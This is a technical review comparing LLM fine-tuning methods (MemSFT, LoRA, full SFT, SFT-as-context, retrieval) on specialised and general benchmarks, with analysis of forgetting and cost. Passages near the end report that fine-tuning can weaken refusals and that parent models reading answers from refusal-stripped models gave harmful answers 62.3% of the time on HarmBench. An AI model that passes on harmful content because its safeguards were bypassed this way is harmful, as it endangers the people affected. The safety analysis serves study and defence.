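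### The tasks and the tests

For biology, the researchers trained on 500,000 examples from Biology-Instructions, the 21-task benchmark also used for the Intern model. The answers average only 18 tokens. The score is the mean over the tasks. Guessing earns about 0 on most of them and up to 50 on a few.

The geoscience experiment used 30,000 examples of the seismic-wave task from the OpenSWI dataset. The model estimates speeds from surface measurements and is scored by root-mean-square error, so lower is better. The experiment did not use OpenSWI's version with deeper profiles because the models could not reliably write those answers in the right format. The law experiment used 55,295 Chinese legal examples for training and 19 tasks from the LawBench benchmark for testing.

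General ability is the average score on the same five tests as in the router experiments. C-Eval is the Chinese exam test, and INCLUDE is the multilingual test of regional knowledge. The models ran in Qwen3's thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning before answering, on every test except INCLUDE.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA each produced a separate model for every combination of backbone and field, whereas MemSFT used one 8-billion-parameter memory per field with all the Qwen3 backbones. All methods made one pass through the biology data and three through the geoscience data. On the law data, full fine-tuning and the memory made three passes and LoRA made one.

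### Biology

| Model | Biology | General average | MATH-500 | IFEval | MMLU-Redux | C-Eval | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.07 | 80.56 | 95.5 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 79.3 | 55.5 |
| with full SFT | 37.34 | 67.04 | 85.2 | 47.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 50.8 |
| with LoRA | 32.07 | 63.48 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 76.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| with MemSFT | 42.84 | 81.15 | 96.4 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 79.2 | 58.2 |
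| Qwen3-14B | 6.64 | 83.22 | 96.4 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 60.9 |
| with full SFT | 41.16 | 51.83 | 31.2 | 18.9 | 72.7 | 79.7 | 56.7 |
| with LoRA | 32.07 | 73.61 | 96.0 | 44.0 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 57.7 |
| with MemSFT | 42.92 | 83.62 | 96.5 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 83.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.25 | 85.39 | 96.9 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 86.7 | 67.2 |
| with full SFT | 43.75 | 59.81 | 68.9 | 30.9 | 57.0 | 82.8 | 59.5 |
| with LoRA | 41.36 | 81.65 | 95.8 | 71.9 | 90.7 | 85.8 | 64.0 |
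| with MemSFT | 42.82 | 85.33 | 96.9 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 86.5 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.14 | 87.07 | 96.1 | 84.8 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 71.2 |
| with MemSFT | 42.05 | 87.11 | 96.6 | 84.8 | 93.4 | 89.9 | 70.9 |

With the 14-billion-parameter backbone, full fine-tuning raised the biology score to 41.16 but cut the general average by 31 points. LoRA raised the biology score less and cut the general average by almost 10 points. MemSFT had the highest biology score, and its general average was 0.40 points above the original model's.

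That small rise is probably not a real improvement. Almost all of it comes from INCLUDE, which rose from 60.9 to 62.8, while the average on the other four tests changed by 0.04 points. The INCLUDE score was also 62.8 with the geoscience memory and with the legal memory. Three unrelated memories are unlikely to add the same amount of regional knowledge, so the cause may be a difference in how the evaluation software handles a combined model.

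On biology alone, MemSFT's lead over full fine-tuning shrank as the backbone grew. It was 5.5 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.8 at 14 billion, but at 32 billion full fine-tuning was ahead by 0.9. Nearly all of the lead at 14 billion comes from two tasks about where certain proteins bind to DNA. MemSFT did better on 11 of the 21 tasks and full fine-tuning on nine. The paper reports one trained model per method, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that either method is better.

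LoRA's results varied much more. It forgot more than full fine-tuning with the smallest backbone but far less with the 32-billion-parameter one. At that size, it came within 1.5 points of MemSFT on biology and lost 3.7 points of general ability, making it the closest competitor in the table.

### Geoscience, law and an older model

In geoscience, the original models' errors ranged from 103.07 for the smallest to 0.96 for the largest. All three methods brought the error below 1:

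| Qwen3 backbone | Full SFT: error | General change | LoRA: error | General change | MemSFT: error | General change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.51 | −24.0 | 0.52 | −12.8 | 0.47 | +0.6 |
| 14B | 0.62 | −25.1 | 0.80 | −8.6 | 0.47 | +0.6 |
| 32B | 0.49 | −21.7 | 0.50 | −7.0 | 0.47 | 0.0 |
| 235B | not run | | not run | | 0.47 | +0.2 |

MemSFT had the lowest error throughout, though at 32 billion parameters the three methods were close. Fine-tuning lowered scores on different tests than it had in biology. With the 14-billion-parameter backbone, LoRA lost 31 points on MATH-500 and 4 on IFEval, whereas in biology it had lost 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 42 on IFEval.

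Two smaller experiments tested law with Qwen3-14B, and biology with LLaMA2-13B and a 7-billion-parameter memory from the same family:

| Method | Law, Qwen3-14B | General average | Biology, LLaMA2-13B | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.83 | 83.22 | −18.28 | 33.74 |
| Full SFT | 55.03 | 72.96 | 32.45 | 22.47 |
| LoRA | 56.45 | 69.71 | 10.35 | 29.01 |
| MemSFT | 56.47 | 83.79 | 32.95 | 33.80 |

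LoRA and MemSFT nearly tied on the legal benchmark, but MemSFT's average depends heavily on one task. On named-entity recognition, which involves picking out items such as names from a text, the original model scored 7.0, MemSFT 71.1 and the other two methods about 41. Without that task, LoRA averages 57.3, slightly ahead of full fine-tuning at 55.8 and MemSFT at 55.7, but its MATH-500 score fell from 96.4 to 51.8 after training on the legal data.

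The LLaMA2 result suggests that the method is not specific to Qwen3. It is weaker evidence about retention, because LLaMA2 is a much less able model, scoring 7.1 on MATH-500 before any training, and so had less ability to lose. The original model's biology score is negative because some of the tasks are scored by correlation.

### The memory supplies the specialised answers

MemSFT's biology score hardly changed with the size of the backbone, staying between 42.05 and 42.92 from 8 to 235 billion parameters, and its geoscience error was 0.47 at every size. Full fine-tuning's biology score rose with model size, from 37.34 to 41.16 to 43.75. The frozen backbone seems to add almost nothing to the specialised answers, so the memory's own ability limits their quality. Because of the cost, Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune the 235-billion-parameter model, but on this trend full fine-tuning would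 probably score higher than MemSFT on biology at that size.

A smaller memory lowers that limit. With the 14-billion-parameter backbone, memories of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 30.38, 37.12 and 42.92 on biology. The smallest did worse than LoRA, and the middle one did worse than full fine-tuning. General ability stayed at the original level with all three, so a large memory was necessary only for good biology scores.

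The researchers also replaced the memory with a Qwen3-8B model that had received ordinary SFT on the same biology data, and trained a new router for it:

| Module attached to the frozen Qwen3-14B | Biology | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 83.22 |
| Ordinary SFT model | 37.34 | 83.81 |
| Memory trained to imitate retrieval | 42.92 | 83.62 |

The retrieval-based training raised the biology score by 5.6 points but did not improve retention. The system kept its general ability equally well with an ordinary fine-tuned specialist, so the retention comes from the frozen backbone and the router.

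With the router, the ordinary specialist scored 37.34, exactly what the fully fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored alone. The match could be chance, since LoRA's averages at 8 and 14 billion parameters are also identical (32.07) despite quite different individual task scores. But together with the flat scores across backbones, it suggests that the router relies almost entirely on the specialist for biology questions. If so, a developer might do nearly as well by keeping the original assistant and an ordinary fine-tuned copy and sending each question to one of them. The paper does not test this simpler arrangement.

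### Mixed data and scaled-down changes

Wang and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for forgetting, both with LoRA on Qwen3-14B in biology.

Mixed-data training adds general examples to the specialised ones, so the loss also rises when the model's general answers get worse. The researchers combined the 500,000 biology examples with 500,000 from the same NVIDIA dataset as the router's general examples.

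The second remedy, in the style of a method called Wise-FT, shrinks the change after training:

weights = original weights + γ × LoRA change

The model is the original when the scale γ is 0 and fully adapted when γ is 1. Changing γ requires no further training.

| Method | Biology | MATH-500 | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.64 | 96.4 | 85.7 | 83.22 |
| LoRA, scale 0.2 | 8.25 | 96.5 | 85.8 | 83.22 |
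| LoRA, scale 0.4 | 19.05 | 96.5 | 85.4 | 83.09 |
| LoRA, scale 0.6 | 27.39 | 96.3 | 82.6 | 82.15 |
| LoRA, scale 0.8 | 31.19 | 96.0 | 63.8 | 77.95 |
| LoRA, full change | 32.07 | 96.0 | 44.0 | 73.61 |
| LoRA with mixed data | 34.52 | 91.3 | 70.6 | 78.52 |
| MemSFT | 42.92 | 96.5 | 85.4 | 83.62 |

Scaling down LoRA's weight change worked well for a method that takes so little compute. At a scale of 0.6, the model kept 82% of LoRA's biology gain and avoided 89% of its general loss. Under the second-order formula, the loss would fall with the square of the scale, to 36% of its original size, but it fell to 11%. The tradeoff was especially poor for the last fifth of the change, which added 0.9 points of biology and removed 4.3 points of general ability.

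Mixing general data into LoRA's training raised its biology score by 2.5 points and its general ability score by 4.9 compared with plain LoRA, though its MATH-500 score fell. MemSFT ranks first on gain minus loss, at 36.7, followed by LoRA with mixed data at 23.2, the 0.6 scale at 19.7, plain LoRA at 15.8 and full fine-tuning at 3.1.

These baselines are better than those in most papers on forgetting, but they could be stronger. Both remedies used the LoRA recipe that had learned far less biology than full fine-tuning. Nobody has reported the results of scaling down the full fine-tuning change, adding general data to full fine-tuning, or combining the two remedies. Scaling is also worth trying on the 32-billion-parameter LoRA model. If it worked as it did at 14 billion parameters, a scale of 0.8 would lower the biology score by about one point and recover nearly half of the 3.7 points lost.

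The comparison also included only one mixture. According to *Finetune Once* (2025), mixing often preserves general ability, but the best ratio depends on the field, so developers have to search for it. Trying every ratio from 1:1 to 1:5 means processing 20 times as much data as the specialised set contains.

The source of the general answers may matter too. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless examples written by the model itself preserves its capabilities, while answers from other models can damage them. The MemSFT mixture used answers from a ready-made dataset, so answers generated by Qwen3-14B itself might have preserved its abilities better.

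Some direct-update methods reduce forgetting by choosing which weights to train. In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues estimate how much each row of a matrix in the model's feedforward blocks contributes to its answers on MMLU. They then train only the rows that contribute least, taking the same number from each layer because concentrating the changes in a few layers made forgetting worse. They report significantly better retention than other parameter-efficient methods, with new-task scores comparable to those of full fine-tuning. Choosing rows based on MMLU could still change weights that matter for following instructions. The MemSFT paper does not include a method of this kind.

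### How well the researchers tuned the baselines

The researchers used rank 8 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA across all backbones and fields "for consistency and comparability". But they varied the memory's learning rate by field, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ in law to 5 × 10⁻⁵ in geoscience, and adjusted the router's rate for each backbone. For full fine-tuning, the paper gives the number of passes and the warm-up period but no learning rate, so readers can't tell whether the weight updates were small or large.

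Some of the results suggest poor settings. Larger models usually learn better from the same data, but full fine-tuning had a larger geoscience error with the 14-billion-parameter model than with the 8-billion one, and lost more than twice as much general ability in biology. LoRA's score for predicting protein stability fell from 44.2 with the smaller model to 6.2 with the larger.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a range of training settings on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with four business datasets. The best learning rate was about 1 × 10⁻³ for LoRA at rank 64 and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. Higher ranks helped up to about 64. LoRA then achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss on held-out examples of the task. In the MemSFT biology runs at 14 billion parameters, LoRA achieved only 74% of full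 fine-tuning's gain in score. The measures and tasks differ, but the gap may mean that LoRA could have learned more in the MemSFT runs.

MemSFT's LoRA learning rate was not necessarily too low. The two studies scale the LoRA product differently, by 2 in one and 0.5 in the other, so their rates are not directly comparable. The best rate for learning a new task also may not be the best for retaining existing abilities. O'Neill and colleagues chose rates by loss on the new task, and their models became worse at following instructions. Qwen3-8B scored 78% on IFEval before fine-tuning, 73% after two passes of full fine-tuning on one of the datasets, and 34% after eight. LoRA models lost about as much as fully fine-tuned ones.

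Fine-tuning can also leave the same assistant's general abilities intact. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 42,000 examples to classify cyber harm with one-token answers. Its IFEval score was 85.4% before and 85.6% after, and its score on a harder version of MMLU did not change measurably. In the MemSFT biology run, full fine-tuning lowered this assistant's IFEval score by 37 points.

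Wang and colleagues attribute part of the heavy loss in biology to the data, since DNA and protein sequences look nothing like ordinary instructions. The short answers may also have contributed, because a model trained to reply in 18 tokens could stop reasoning at length, which the general tests in thinking mode depend on. In the fully fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, scores on MATH-500 and IFEval fell by 65 and 67 points, while the score on INCLUDE, which requires no written answer, fell by 4. If this explanation is right, the model retains some of its mathematical ability, and training on a modest number of examples with written-out reasoning might restore its performance. The one-token classifier shows that short answers don't always have this effect.

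A learning-rate sweep would have settled much of this, but the MemSFT paper reports none for full fine-tuning or LoRA. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes one for a rival method, SDFT, to check that SDFT's weaker results were not just due to a bad learning rate. The sweep covers five or six rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for each model and dataset, with everything else kept fixed.

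Better tuning of SFT would probably narrow MemSFT's advantage in biology without removing it. Joshi and colleagues recovered 9 points of general ability on ToolUse by changing only the learning rate and batch size. But their tuned SFT still lost 9.9 points on the bar exam, and DNA sequences are further from an assistant's existing knowledge than legal questions.

### Losses the general average misses

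MemSFT can preserve a skill on general tests but still weaken it within the specialised field. The clearest example is calculating criminal damages, where Qwen3-14B lost 17 points with the legal memory, although its MATH-500 score did not fall. Full and low-rank fine-tuning both did even worse on this task.

Other legal tasks went in different directions:

| Legal task | Original | Full SFT | LoRA | MemSFT |
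|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating damages | 95.6 | 62.8 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 54.8 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 54.8 |
| Proofreading documents | 30.8 | 55.3 | 62.9 | 23.7 |
| Analysing cases | 45.0 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 62.4 |

Full and low-rank fine-tuning both damaged the model's reading comprehension, while MemSFT scored only very slightly below the original. On proofreading, fine-tuning brought large gains, but MemSFT scored below the original. In all, MemSFT scored lower than the original on six of the 19 tasks.

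The researchers ran no safety benchmark, which is a serious gap because fine-tuning on harmless chemistry and law can weaken a model's refusals. A frozen backbone might preserve refusals for most harmful requests, since the router should give the memory little weight there. Dangerous biology questions are a harder case because the router may classify them as biology and send them to a memory whose training examples contain sequence predictions and no refusals. The five general tests also leave out programming, tool use and long conversations.

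### What training and running a memory costs

Wang and colleagues estimate that adapting all four Qwen3 backbones to biology takes 9.23 EFLOPs with MemSFT, 27.37 with LoRA and 41.05 with full fine-tuning. An EFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. For full fine-tuning they use the standard estimate

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

and for LoRA they replace the 6 with a 4. The biology data has 90 million tokens, so fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes 4.32 EFLOPs. Training the memory costs the same, and MemSFT adds 1.44 EFLOPs to build the datastore plus the cost of a router for each backbone.

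The saving comes from reusing one memory. Applying the same formulas to single backbones gives a different picture:

| Backbones adapted | Full SFT | LoRA | MemSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B only | 4.32 | 2.88 | 6.28 |
| 14B only | 7.56 | 5.04 | 6.47 |
| 235B only | 11.88 | 7.92 | 6.73 |
| All four | 41.05 | 27.37 | 9.23 |

For somebody who wants one specialised 8-billion-parameter assistant, MemSFT is the most expensive of the three. It becomes the cheapest for very large backbones or for several at once. (The 235-billion-parameter model uses 22 billion parameters per token, and the estimates for it count only those.)

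A measured run with the 14-billion-parameter backbone took 91.3 GPU-hours in total, including 84.7 for training the memory. Building the search index and finding the neighbours, which the EFLOP estimate omits, took only 1.6 GPU-hours. The paper gives no GPU-hours for full fine-tuning or LoRA, so actual running times can't be compared.

The larger omission is the computation needed to run the model after training. Running the memory adds 57% to the computation for a 14-billion-parameter backbone and doubles it for an 8-billion one, while fully fine-tuned models and merged LoRAs add none. Wang, in *MemSFT-Qwen3-Bio-Memory-8B*, gives instructions for loading both the backbone and the memory onto a GPU at 16-bit precision. With the 14-billion-parameter backbone, their weights take up about 44 gigabytes, compared with 28 for the backbone alone.

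By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter memory adds 16 billion operations per token. This extra computation would offset the 31.8 EFLOPs that MemSFT saves over full fine-tuning across the four backbones after about 2 billion tokens of use, or about 20 days for a service handling 100 million tokens a day. Skipping the memory on clearly general questions would reduce the extra computation, but the published method runs both models every time.

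### Replications and the missing comparison

MemSFT appears not to have been independently replicated as of early December 2026. The trained memories and 11 routers are public, so a replication would be fairly easy to attempt. Wang cautions in *MemSFT-Qwen3-Routers* that performance outside the listed combinations of backbone, memory and field "has not been established". Rerunning these files could confirm MemSFT's own scores, but settling the doubts about the baselines would require retraining them at several learning rates.

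The biology memory for the 397-billion-parameter Intern model is a second use of the method, but it comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of the MemSFT researchers also work. Its model card, *Intern-MemDec-4B*, describes general performance with the memory as "broadly comparable" and gives no figures. The same project offers some evidence in favour of direct training. Without any memory, the 397-billion-parameter backbone scored 56.92 on Biology-Instructions, well above every MemSFT result, and it is also a capable general assistant. This isn't a controlled comparison, because its developers had included scientific material in pretraining and then put the model through a long post-training programme, but it does show that one set of weights can combine high biology scores with broad general ability.

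No published experiment seems to compare a frozen assistant plus a separate memory with SFT tuned for retention. Related studies each lack a piece of it:

- Gupta and colleagues attached memory layers to a frozen assistant and compared them with LoRA and full fine-tuning, but used one learning rate for each.
- Lin and colleagues did compare whole trade-off curves, and the memory came out ahead. Their memory was part of the model from pretraining, however, and the model was not an assistant.
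- The Anchored Learning experiments of Wang, Sun and colleagues include a conservative form of SFT called Low-SFT, which kept less general ability than their own method at similar new-task scores. Both methods change the model's weights, so the experiments don't test a frozen backbone.

The missing experiment would be feasible on Qwen3-14B. Five full fine-tuning runs on the biology data at different learning rates would take about 38 EFLOPs by the formula above, slightly less than the paper's estimate for fine-tuning all four backbones once. Scaling down the weight changes from each run would add more points to the trade-off curve with no further training. Some of the runs should include general data to match the general examples that the router receives.

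## Giving the frozen model a specialist's answer to read

SFT-as-context, a method from October 2026, needs only text, whereas adapters need a model's hidden states and a mixed-in memory needs its next-token probabilities. A fine-tuned model answers the question first. Its unchanged parent, the model it started from, then reads that answer and writes the final one. In the published tests, the pair kept most of the fine-tuned model's specialist skill and most of the parent's general ability, and did better than either model alone on questions that needed both. The drawbacks are that the method must generate two answers in sequence and that the parent tends to pass on a bad answer.

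### The two passes

For mathematics and coding, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes this procedure:

1. The fine-tuned model receives the question and writes an answer, usually after a long stretch of reasoning.
2. A program removes the reasoning and places the answer in a new prompt, between two copies of the question.
3. The prompt tells the parent to return the answer unchanged unless it contains a concrete error or breaks an explicit requirement. In that case, the parent should make the smallest correction that fixes it.
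4. The parent writes the final answer.

Removing the second copy of the question reduced the share of answers to mathematics problems that followed every formatting rule from 45.8% to 36.1%, but hardly changed correctness.

The nutrition prompt gives the specialist's estimate even more weight, instructing the parent to use it by default and override a number only if it is impossible given the meal description. The developer therefore decides in advance which model to trust for what, whereas in MemSFT a trained router determines this.

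### Results on 19 pairs of models

The researchers tested eight mathematics specialists, eight coding specialists and three nutrition specialists on 11 benchmarks. The mathematics and coding models were public downloads that other groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 assistants. The researchers trained the nutrition models themselves on 40,000 English meal descriptions. The table gives averages over the pairs in each field:

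| Test | Parent | Fine-tuned model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics, % | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, mathematics models, % | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming, % | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, coding models, % | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Nutrition error, English meals (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Nutrition error, other languages (lower is better) | 85.6 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
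| Answers in the user's language, % | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

On AIME, the combination kept 42.5 of the 44.7 points that fine-tuning had added. The nutrition specialists almost always answered in English, whatever the language of the question, but the parent restored the right language in most cases. However, the program that checks the language only looks for English phrases such as "contributes about", so it would miss an English answer that used other words.

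A second pass alone doesn't explain the gains. When the parent read its own first answer, its error on English meals was 36.6, slightly worse than before. When the specialist read its own answer, it used the right language only 1.3% of the time.

The frozen model doesn't have to be the one the specialist was fine-tuned from. On English meals, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model from Google, had an error of 17.44, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had an error of 16.46. When Gemini read the small model's answers, its error fell to 14.08, so it did more than copy them.

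The specialists' general scores had fallen by 33 points on average, but the experiments don't show that such a large loss was unavoidable, because they include no specialist tuned to retain general abilities. The researchers also checked 11 models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. Those models scored only 0.2 points below their parent models on IFEval, so there was almost no loss to recover.

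### Questions that need both abilities at once

In one example, the task was to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1 and to write the solution entirely in lower case. The parent wrote in lower case but made arithmetic errors and answered −8x + 3. The specialist found the right answer, −13x + 3, but used capital letters. The combination kept the specialist's derivation and rewrote it in lower case.

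Separate averages for correctness and format compliance don't show how often a model achieves both on the same problem. A model that solves 50 of 100 problems and follows the format on 50 could do both on 50 problems or on none.

Separate tests also miss interference between the two demands. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three formatting rules. Of the 23 reasoning models tested, 21 solved fewer problems when the prompt included the rules. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.3%.

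The SFT-as-context researchers therefore counted joint successes, where the answer is correct and obeys every rule. They did this for MathIF and for LiveCodeBenchIF, their own version of the programming test, which asks for exactly three comment lines. They also calculated the score of a perfect router that always picks the better of the two models' answers:

| Joint success, % | Parent | Fine-tuned model | Perfect router | Combination |
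|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF | 21.1 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 30.7 |
| LiveCodeBenchIF | 6.4 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 20.7 |

Fine-tuning raised correctness on MathIF from 40.6% to 65.0% but lowered joint success from 21.1% to 15.1%. Measuring only correctness would have missed that the models had become less useful for these requests.

The combination beat the perfect router because it could take the solution from one model and the format from the other. It still failed on more than two thirds of the problems. Its lead on the programming test was small, and one of the eight pairs did worse than the router.

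The perfect router sets a limit only for systems in which one model writes the whole answer. Token-level methods can combine two models within an answer, but a simple version did badly on nutrition. The researchers averaged the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-8B and its specialist equally. On 100 non-English queries, this mixture used the right language 36% of the time, compared with 67% for SFT-as-context. The specialist gave the English word "contributes" such a high probability that it was often chosen even after averaging. A trained router might have avoided this, but the researchers didn't test one.

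### When the parent makes the answer worse

The most common failure on MathIF came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small parent that often returned only a boxed final answer. One problem asked for the combined size of two baseball teams and required the response to include the word "number" and contain no commas. Both models followed these rules when they answered alone, but the combination returned little more than "33", without the required word. The prompt's instruction to return "only the final response" may have encouraged this. On average, pairs with a 7-billion-parameter parent scored 7.5 points below the parent alone at following the rules, while pairs with a 32-billion-parameter parent scored 1.8 points below.

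Harmful answers are a more serious problem. The researchers took seven models that had been deliberately altered to remove their refusals and gave their answers to the unaltered parent models. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the parents alone gave harmful answers 17.4% of the time and the altered models 71.1%. When the parents read the altered models' answers before responding, they gave harmful answers 62.3% of the time. The parents are prompted to check the answer against the task, and a harmful answer to a harmful request passes that check. These models were an extreme case, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, and using an unaltered parent doesn't guarantee that they return.

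### The cost of answering twice

On MathIF, the specialist writes 6,833 tokens on average and the parent adds 342. The second pass adds relatively few tokens mainly because the specialist's reasoning is so long. In nutrition, where the specialist's answers are short, the parent writes about twice as many tokens as the specialist.

For general questions, the first pass generates most of the tokens. On IFEval, the mathematics specialists write 7,469 tokens before the parent writes its 972-token answer. If the parent would have written about as much on its own, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens for a request that didn't need a specialist. The parent also can't start until the specialist has finished, whereas a system that mixes predictions can run both models in parallel. Ki and colleagues report that calling their expert only at selected tokens was much faster than running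 both models throughout, but SFT-as-context has no way to call its specialist selectively.

### The Bayesian argument

The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation. They treat the parent as a mixture of many specialists, one for each domain θ, such as mathematics or nutrition:

Pr(answer | question) = Σ Pr(answer | question, θ) × Pr(θ | question)

The sum runs over all the domains. In this account, the specialist's answer changes only the second factor, the weight on each domain. For example, a nutrition estimate in the prompt shifts weight towards nutrition.

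Suppose the weight on the right domain rises to b, and the parent's answers within that domain are ideal. The combination then gives each answer at least b times its ideal probability, so the KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the combination's is at most −log b, or 0.105 when b is 0.9. The parent alone does worse if it gives the right domain little weight and the other domains lead to sufficiently different answers.

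The increase in divergence is also bounded on general questions. If reading the specialist's answer lowers no domain's weight by more than a fraction ρ, the divergence rises by at most −log(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.1, the limit is again 0.105.

The argument assumes that the parent can already produce ideal answers in the specialist's domain and only needs a cue. This seems implausible for competition problems the parent can't solve, where it more likely copies the specialist's solution. The argument also assumes that the specialist's answer leaves the parent's behaviour within each domain unchanged, which rules out copying. Finally, the theorems assume that each question has a single right domain, so they don't cover questions that need two abilities, where the method's results are most interesting.

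The researchers also measured how much weight one parent, a Gemma model, gave the tokens of the specialist's answer while writing. The answer received 37% of the model's attention to the prompt on nutrition questions and 15% on unrelated ones. This fits the idea that the parent uses relevant answers more, but the shares also depend on the length of each part of the prompt.

### Retrieving training examples instead

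A developer could skip the specialist and put its training examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this on the biology tasks with Qwen3-14B. For each question, they searched the 500,000 examples that had trained the memory. They ranked the examples with BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

The average score rose from 6.64 to 8.02 with one retrieved example, 9.45 with ten and 12.23 with 50, far below MemSFT's 42.92. Using 50 examples raised the score for predicting how well small RNA molecules silence genes from 33.9 to 51.6, about level with the memory, but the score for classifying RNA families fell from 15.9 to 12.5.

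The search method is one likely reason for the poor average. Word matching suits ordinary language, but two DNA sequences can behave alike without sharing an exact string. If the index treats a whole sequence as one word, only an identical sequence will match. The search may then find examples of the same task, which show the answer format but provide little information about the sequence in question.

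Even with a good search, the frozen model has to infer the link between a sequence and a measured property from at most 50 examples, which is hard because the link may appear only across thousands. Training can extract such a pattern from all 500,000 examples and store it in the weights.

An older experiment compares the value of examples with that of a specialist's answer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, combined GPT-3.5 with a much smaller fine-tuned RoBERTa model. One task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same:

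| What GPT-3.5 received | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| 32 training examples | 60.1 |
| The examples, with the specialist's predictions for them | 65.7 |
| Only the specialist's prediction for the test question | 83.6 |
| All of these, with the specialist's confidence | 86.0 |

The specialist alone scored 83.1%, so its answers accounted for most of the improvement. SFT-as-context might therefore work much better than retrieval on the biology tasks, since a parent that performs near chance on DNA would probably keep the specialist's answer, but nobody seems to have tested it there.

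### Knowledge that suits the prompt

Better search might also have raised the BM25 score. In *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) chose examples by the similarity of their protein sequences as well as their questions. This raised scores for word overlap with reference answers by an average of 7 points across several frozen models, including Qwen3-14B. *QProtFuse* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple retrieval outperformed language models built for proteins. However, most questions in the 2025 experiments asked for written descriptions, which a model can adapt from a similar protein's entry, while many of the biology tasks in the MemSFT experiments ask for a measurement or a yes-or-no label.

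Retrieval should work best when someone has already written down the answer in readable form. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models about the function, pathway and location of proteins in *Lost in Tokenization*. DeepSeek-V3 scored 40.8 when given only the raw sequence and 85.0 when given readable notes instead, which standard biology tools had compiled from known features and similar proteins. Intern-S1, which was specially trained on such sequences, went from 43.3 to 86.2.

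Recent events are another good case. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested older 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024. Retrieval raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 27.6% to 65.4%, while further training on the raw text raised it only to 32.0%. That training used LoRA at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning on questions and answers reached 81.3%, but the training and test questions came from the same event descriptions, and the comparison didn't measure general abilities.

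Giving a model written knowledge doesn't always help, even when a suitable textbook exists. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that retrieval from a textbook-style collection did not significantly improve the performance of 4-billion-parameter models on medical licensing questions, but fine-tuning on medical data did. Such questions often describe a patient's symptoms without naming the disease, so a search may miss the relevant passage.
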